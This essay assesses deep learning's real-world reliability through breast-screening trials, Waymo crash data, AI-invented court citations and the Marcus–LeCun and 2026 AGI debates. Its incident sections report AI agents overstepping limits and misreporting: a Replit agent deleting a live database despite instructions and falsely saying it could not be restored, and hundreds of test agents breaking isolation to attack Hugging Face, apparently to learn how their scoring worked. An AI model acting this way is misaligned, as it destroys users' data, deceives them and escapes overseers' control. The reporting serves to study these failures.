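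*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

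| Outcome | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if the whole interval lay below 1.20, and it did. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial (82 cases with AI support against 93 without), but chance could explain the difference.

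The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it too needs careful reading. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} = 80.5\%$$

AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers during the follow-up. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have harmed the patient. The expert panel favours earlier detection as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If the panel is right, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

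AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial is good evidence that this arrangement of software and radiologists works in Swedish screening, but it did not test the software without radiologists. It also tested only one version, and an update can change which women get a second reader. On past mammograms, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial, but both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

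*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where randomised trials have tested AI. Few other uses of AI in medicine have evidence this strong.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Marcus wrote in 2018 that driverless cars might prove unsafe at scale or never become fully autonomous. Waymo now carries passengers without a human driver in several American cities. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table covers the most common types of injury crash.

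| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes of all types than expected. They had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death instead of the expected 58, a reduction of 95%. The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the table does not show how often the Waymo car was in front.

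The estimate for human drivers comes from police records and official mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

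Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison does not correct for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this last point by analysing insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in their analysis, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

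Waymo staff produced most of this evidence. They led the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company's page uses that paper's methods. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis, but outsiders depend on the company for the mileage figures.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35%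 in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher than for people.

These results count against Marcus's warning about safety, but only for one company on the streets where it operates. IIHS also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

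### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record says much about them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the distance in 2016, when the latest American figures showed 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower than that takes

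$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100\text{ million}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its record does not meet the condition. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo car did not cause the crash, but the method counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises it again.

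If a fleet were only slightly safer than human drivers, it would take billions of miles of driving to show it. The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes deaths on motorways and country roads. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, but a large reduction in the whole category does not show that deaths fell by the same proportion.

### Invented court cases and deleted files

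Most field evidence on language models consists of individual failures. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since compiled a public database of cases in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it listed more than 500 cases, many involving people who represented themselves.

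Courts are unusually good at catching this kind of error, because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up the citation. The database still omits false citations that nobody checked and those that a lawyer removed before filing. The count alone doesn't show whether the database's growth reflects wider use of chatbots, closer checking or less reliable models.

Agents can do damage before anyone has a chance to check their work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to make further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases.

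In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, destroyed a user's files while reorganising his folders. By the user's reconstruction, its command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. Each file it then tried to move overwrote the one before. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

### What a count of failures cannot show

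Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times the system could have failed. Suppose courts found invented citations in 1,000 filings. If lawyers and litigants had used AI for 100,000 filings, the rate would be 1%, but if they had used it for 10 million, it would be 0.01%. Nobody knows how many filings they have used AI for, or how many tasks coding agents complete without deleting anything.

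A growing fleet of driverless cars can have more incidents without becoming more dangerous, because the number of incidents can rise while the rate per mile falls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared public reports of incidents involving driverless cars with the miles such cars had driven in California. The monthly number of incidents rose very slightly, while the number per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the rate is unreliable because the incidents came from several states while the mileage came from one.

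Some comparisons can be made without knowing how many miles the cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, using reports from every company that has to file them. Even if intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, they could still be more frequent per mile if those cars crashed much more often overall. A single incident can also refute a claim that something never happens, and it may reveal a fault that engineers can fix.

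### Competent actions that nobody authorised

Some harmful acts by AI systems are not errors of approximation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

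The agents in the Hugging Face breach performed a difficult task well, but nobody had authorised it. Although the Replit agent also broke an instruction, deleting the database did not help with its task, so it counts as a failure of competence. Better accuracy should make mistaken deletions rarer, but it could make an unauthorised attack more effective. The Hugging Face breach is therefore evidence about whether developers can control their agents, and should be counted separately from wrong answers.

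### Where the successes come from

Of the systems in this section, breast-screening software and Waymo's taxis have the strongest records, and both have narrow tasks. The software used in the MASAI trial only checks mammograms for breast cancer. Waymo chooses which streets its cars use, so it can limit how much conditions differ from those it has tested. A chatbot or coding agent accepts almost any request, so its developer cannot test most of them in advance.

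People also measure the results of both systems. Swedish researchers followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed, and American law requires Waymo to report its crashes. Learned weather models also have the advantage of measured results.

A person or a fixed rule can also stop an error before it does harm. In MASAI, a radiologist reads every mammogram, whatever score the software gives it. Replit's rule separates the development database from the live one, so a wrong command during development cannot reach the live data. Lawyers who filed invented cases could also have checked them first, but did not.

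No trial has isolated the effect of these safeguards, and the systems that have them may also be better in other ways. Some forms of human supervision are also unreliable. IIHS warns that drivers who only have to supervise a partly automated car grow inattentive, and that many trust the technology too much. MASAI's radiologists had to judge each mammogram themselves, which may be one reason the arrangement worked.

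## What researchers conclude and why they disagree

Almost everyone who argues about deep learning accepts that it makes strange mistakes. They disagree about what causes the mistakes and whether later systems will stop making them. The dispute has recurred repeatedly, most visibly in 2018 and 2026, and Marcus took the same side both times.

### The exchange of 2018

Marcus released his paper on 2 January 2018, and two days later Dietterich called it a "disappointing article" on Twitter. In that post, which The Next Web reproduces, he complained that Marcus barely covered successes such as machine translation. His main objection, quoted in Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, was that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". A translation network, for example, forms a representation of a sentence in memory and generates the translation from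 it. Dietterich wrote that this worked better than anything from symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who was then directing AI research at Facebook, wrote that "Tom is exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, usually from a person. He also wrote that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero".

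The paper gives little support to the charge of confusion. Marcus devotes a section to unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, and names LeCun among those who recommend it. He predicts there that such systems will still need large amounts of data, and says he sees no progress in them towards open-ended inference. He was right about the data, since language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and need vast amounts of it. But he was wrong about inference, because chatbots now routinely answer the kind of question he placed outside the method's proper scope, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

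Marcus defended himself later that month in the essay *In defense of skepticism about deep learning*. He did so again in December, after another quarrel on Twitter, in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). He granted Dietterich that nobody had proved where the limits of deep learning lie and that the method was still developing, but replied that repeated failures are good evidence of some limit. His newest example was a network that mistook a school bus in an unusual position for a snowplough. Grohs and Voigtlaender have since proved one limit, but it applies to every method that learns from samples alone. Another method can avoid this limit only by also using knowledge from other sources, which is what Marcus wanted.

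By then, LeCun accepted much of the criticism of deep learning. *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense* (pbokelly, 2018), a blog post, quotes a *Wired* article in which LeCun agrees that deep learning needs too much training data, cannot reason and lacks common sense. He still maintained that deep learning, properly designed, could solve these problems. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) compared a series of LeCun's statements with older ones of his own and claimed victory. Marcus is hardly a neutral judge, and the two men agreed mainly about what deep learning lacked, while still disagreeing about how to supply it.

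### The exchange of 2026

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They judge models by the standard people apply to each other, which is ability in many fields with real skill in each. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they sort the evidence into levels. The lowest is a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. An expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving. They hold that leading models have reached both levels. They do not require revolutionary discoveries, which few people make, to count a system as AGI.

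In a 2025 Turing test at UC San Diego, judges chose between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would have scored about 50%, so the higher score suggests the test partly measures what judges expect a person to sound like.

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that AGI originally meant competence that holds up in unfamiliar settings. They argue that benchmark scores cannot establish this, partly because developers train for the benchmarks. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the preprint of their response, describes the error as "conflating increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations with intelligence itself".

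Some researchers compare language models with pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded on new photographs, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The comparison shows that similar outputs can come from different processes, but not which process a language model uses.

Their most useful evidence is an experiment that compared how language models and people judge whether news sources are reliable. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty. Scoring only the verdicts would have hidden this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on a system to indicate when its answers are uncertain.

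Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. But firms can fail to profit even from a capable system, for example because reorganising work around it is expensive.

Other critics challenge the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism, a theory that defines minds by what they do rather than what they are made of.

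Much of this disagreement is about how to define general intelligence. Chen and colleagues don't require perfect reliability, because no person has it, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat reliability as central. The two groups could therefore accept all the same measurements and still disagree. Neither definition is enough to decide whether to trust a system, since an intelligent person can also be careless.

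### What a failure on an easy case reveals

When a system solves hard problems but fails on an easy one, critics infer that it lacks a mechanism that would have made the easy one trivial. Marcus thinks this mechanism is an operation over variables. The instruction "return x" works for any x, including values the programmer never considered, and the network that returned 14 for 15 had no such operation. He expects patches such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, to fall short for the same reason. His 2018 paper describes data augmentation as an attempt to broaden the training space itself.

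Several experiments fit this account. Training on distracting sentences mostly taught a reading system to ignore the last sentence, and CLIP recognised drawings largely because it had trained on drawings. But broadening the data can help a great deal. If the training data come to cover nearly everything users ask, a missing mechanism will do users little harm.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a strange failure reflects a deep difference between people and machines and when it is only superficial. He borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. The distinction matters for the striped "school bus" because the classifier had no label for a pattern of stripes. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed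 people similar patterns with two labels each, and people tended to pick the label the network had chosen. This makes the label less bizarre, but it does not justify the network's high confidence.

A tester can look for an ability that a model has but isn't showing by removing an obstacle without supplying the answer. A better prompt let one language model translate nearly all the SCAN commands, so the model already had the ability. Shorter answers did not fix Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on the Tower of Hanoi, so length was not the main obstacle there. Whether a model lacks an ability or only fails to show it matters a good deal to a scientist who wants to understand the model, but less to a user with a wrong answer, who gains little from knowing that another prompt would have worked.

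### Why famous failures keep disappearing

Defenders of deep learning expect later models to fix what current ones get wrong. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models with ENIAC, a general-purpose computer from 1945. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property of generality.

The record gives this view some support, since the best systems can now handle the SCAN commands and the question about the carrot. However, developers can train on failures that critics have made famous, so passing one of these examples is weak evidence that a model would pass others like it. Results on new problems are better evidence, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath rose fast.

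Later models have mostly eliminated failures of ability, but progress has been slower on failures of consistency, where a small change to the input turns a right answer into a wrong one. Irrelevant sentences misled reading systems in 2017 and a reasoning model in 2024, and even the most robust image classifiers are still less accurate on images altered to fool them.

The two camps also argue over claims that are compatible, since current systems may be unable to do something that later systems will do. Vague claims make the disagreement harder to settle. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviews his own statements from 2022, including one that machines are far from being able to "genuinely understand human language". He scores it as still true, while noting that some people see a superficial understanding. No experiment could change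 that score unless he first specified what would count as genuine understanding.

### Whether human error is a fair comparison

Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and cognitive biases, yet nobody denies that they are intelligent. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner goes further and argues that critics judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation".

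The argument works against anyone who demands perfection. But a user deciding whom to trust also needs to know how often each makes mistakes and on which cases. Researchers compare error patterns with a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which a person and a machine are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Both are then wrong on 1% of cases if κ is 0, and on the same 10% if κ is 1.

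Comparisons of image classifiers with people suggest that the two use very different strategies. Users' experience with colleagues does not prepare them for a model's mistakes, but a careful reviewer is more likely to catch a mistake they would never make themselves. A fault in a model also affects more people than one doctor's blind spot does, because it affects everyone who uses the model.

### Reliability as something to measure separately

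Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as an engineering property and measure it separately from capability, so researchers can improve reliability without first settling what intelligence is. Dietterich similarly told AIhub (2026) that the lesson from safety-critical systems is that "there is no such thing as automation", because people always have to build an organisation around the system to monitor it and find its failure modes early. His examples include Waymo, which had to hire human monitors, and programmers who spend their time watching over AI-written code.

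Dietterich expects consumers to dislike agents because they will not want to pay the price of monitoring. A simple calculation shows when that price is worth paying. Suppose a task takes a person t minutes, an agent gets it right with probability p, and checking the result takes c minutes. If the person redoes every failed task, using the agent saves time only when

$$c + (1-p)\,t < t, \quad \text{that is, when } c < p\,t$$

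If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at a 20-minute task, using it saves time only if checking its work takes less than 18 minutes. Programmers can often run a test much faster than they could write the code, but a person who asks an agent to book a flight may need nearly as long to verify the booking as to make it. This calculation assumes that the check catches every error before it does harm.

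Marcus and his old critic nearly agree on this. In Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), Marcus called unreliability his biggest concern about AI. He said the harm depends on how the system is used, since a wrongly tagged photograph hardly matters but a household robot that knocks over a candle could burn the house down.

A measured failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. Predicting what a system will do in other conditions requires some idea of how it produces its answers, so measurement cannot fully replace the argument about mechanisms.

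### Competing remedies

Marcus proposes hybrids that combine networks with symbolic components. His example of a symbolic rule is f = ma, which gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values no one has seen before. He concedes that purely symbolic systems have often been brittle, and he said in 2019 that the hybrid he wanted did not yet exist. Dietterich's point about translation is a reason for caution, since researchers worked on hand-written translation rules for decades and networks still overtook them.

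LeCun wants networks that learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop so that a system can weigh the consequences of an action before taking it. Marcus has also called for explicit models of the world. A learned world model would still depend on its training data, so engineers would have to check whether the data covered the situation the system faced. Larger models and datasets have widened that coverage more than any other method so far, but they have improved robustness and consistency more slowly.

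Tools and verification are the most widely used remedies, and both sides can cite them as evidence. A calculator is a symbolic program whose rule for addition works for every number, so a language model that needs one for reliable arithmetic supports Marcus's claim that networks are not enough on their own. But he also expected networks to do most of the perception and symbols to play a vital part in abstract reasoning and language. In practice, the network reads the question, selects addition as the operation, picks out the numbers, interprets the result and may also write the program, which counts against that division of labour. Needing a calculator also doesn't show low intelligence, since people use them too.

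Suppose a model sets up 95% of problems correctly, and gets the arithmetic right 60% of the time without help. Its accuracy is then

$$0.95 \times 0.60 = 57\%$$

With a calculator, it rises to 95%. The calculator cannot correct the other 5%, because it returns an exact answer to the wrong problem.

A proof checker contributes even less to the reasoning, since it only accepts or rejects what the network proposes. It can still transform the result. If each attempt at a proof has a 20% chance of being valid, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 is valid is

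$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

Without the checker, the user would have 20 proofs and no quick way to find the valid ones. The checker doesn't make the network more reliable, but the two together almost never return an invalid proof. Whether this supports deep learning or its critics depends on whether one judges the network with the checker or alone.

### What surveys show

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 60% doubted that the field would soon solve the problem of factual accuracy, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Marcus's view of scaling, which drew scorn in 2018, had therefore become the majority view in this group. However, the respondents chose to take part, and they answered before the large gains of 2026. The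 AGI result also depends on what respondents took the term to mean, which is disputed.

In Anthropic's 2026 study of more than 80,000 users of its Claude models, unreliability was the most common concern. This shows that the problem matters to people who use such systems, but it does not measure how often the systems fail.

### How the statements of 2018 stand

Nine of the ten concerns in Marcus's 2018 paper contain the words "thus far". Strictly, they describe the systems of that time, so later progress cannot refute them. The table gives a judgement on whether each one still applies. His separate warning that driverless cars might prove unsafe at scale has not come true for Waymo so far.

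| Deep learning, according to Marcus in 2018 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is data hungry | True of training, but a trained language model can use a new word after one definition |
| Is shallow, with limited capacity for transfer | Much less true, though transfer still depends on related training data |
| Has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure | Overtaken in practice: models write working programs |
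| Struggles with open-ended inference | Largely overtaken |
| Is not sufficiently transparent | Still true: researchers have traced only some of what happens inside |
| Is not well integrated with prior knowledge | Partly overtaken by hybrid solvers, search and tools |
| Cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation | Unsettled, and networks still learn shortcuts |
| Presumes a largely stable world | Partly true: accuracy often falls on data from new sources |
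| Works well as an approximation, but its answers often cannot be fully trusted | Still true of unchecked answers, though errors are rarer in many uses |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Partly true: guarantees are rare, but some products have strong safety records |
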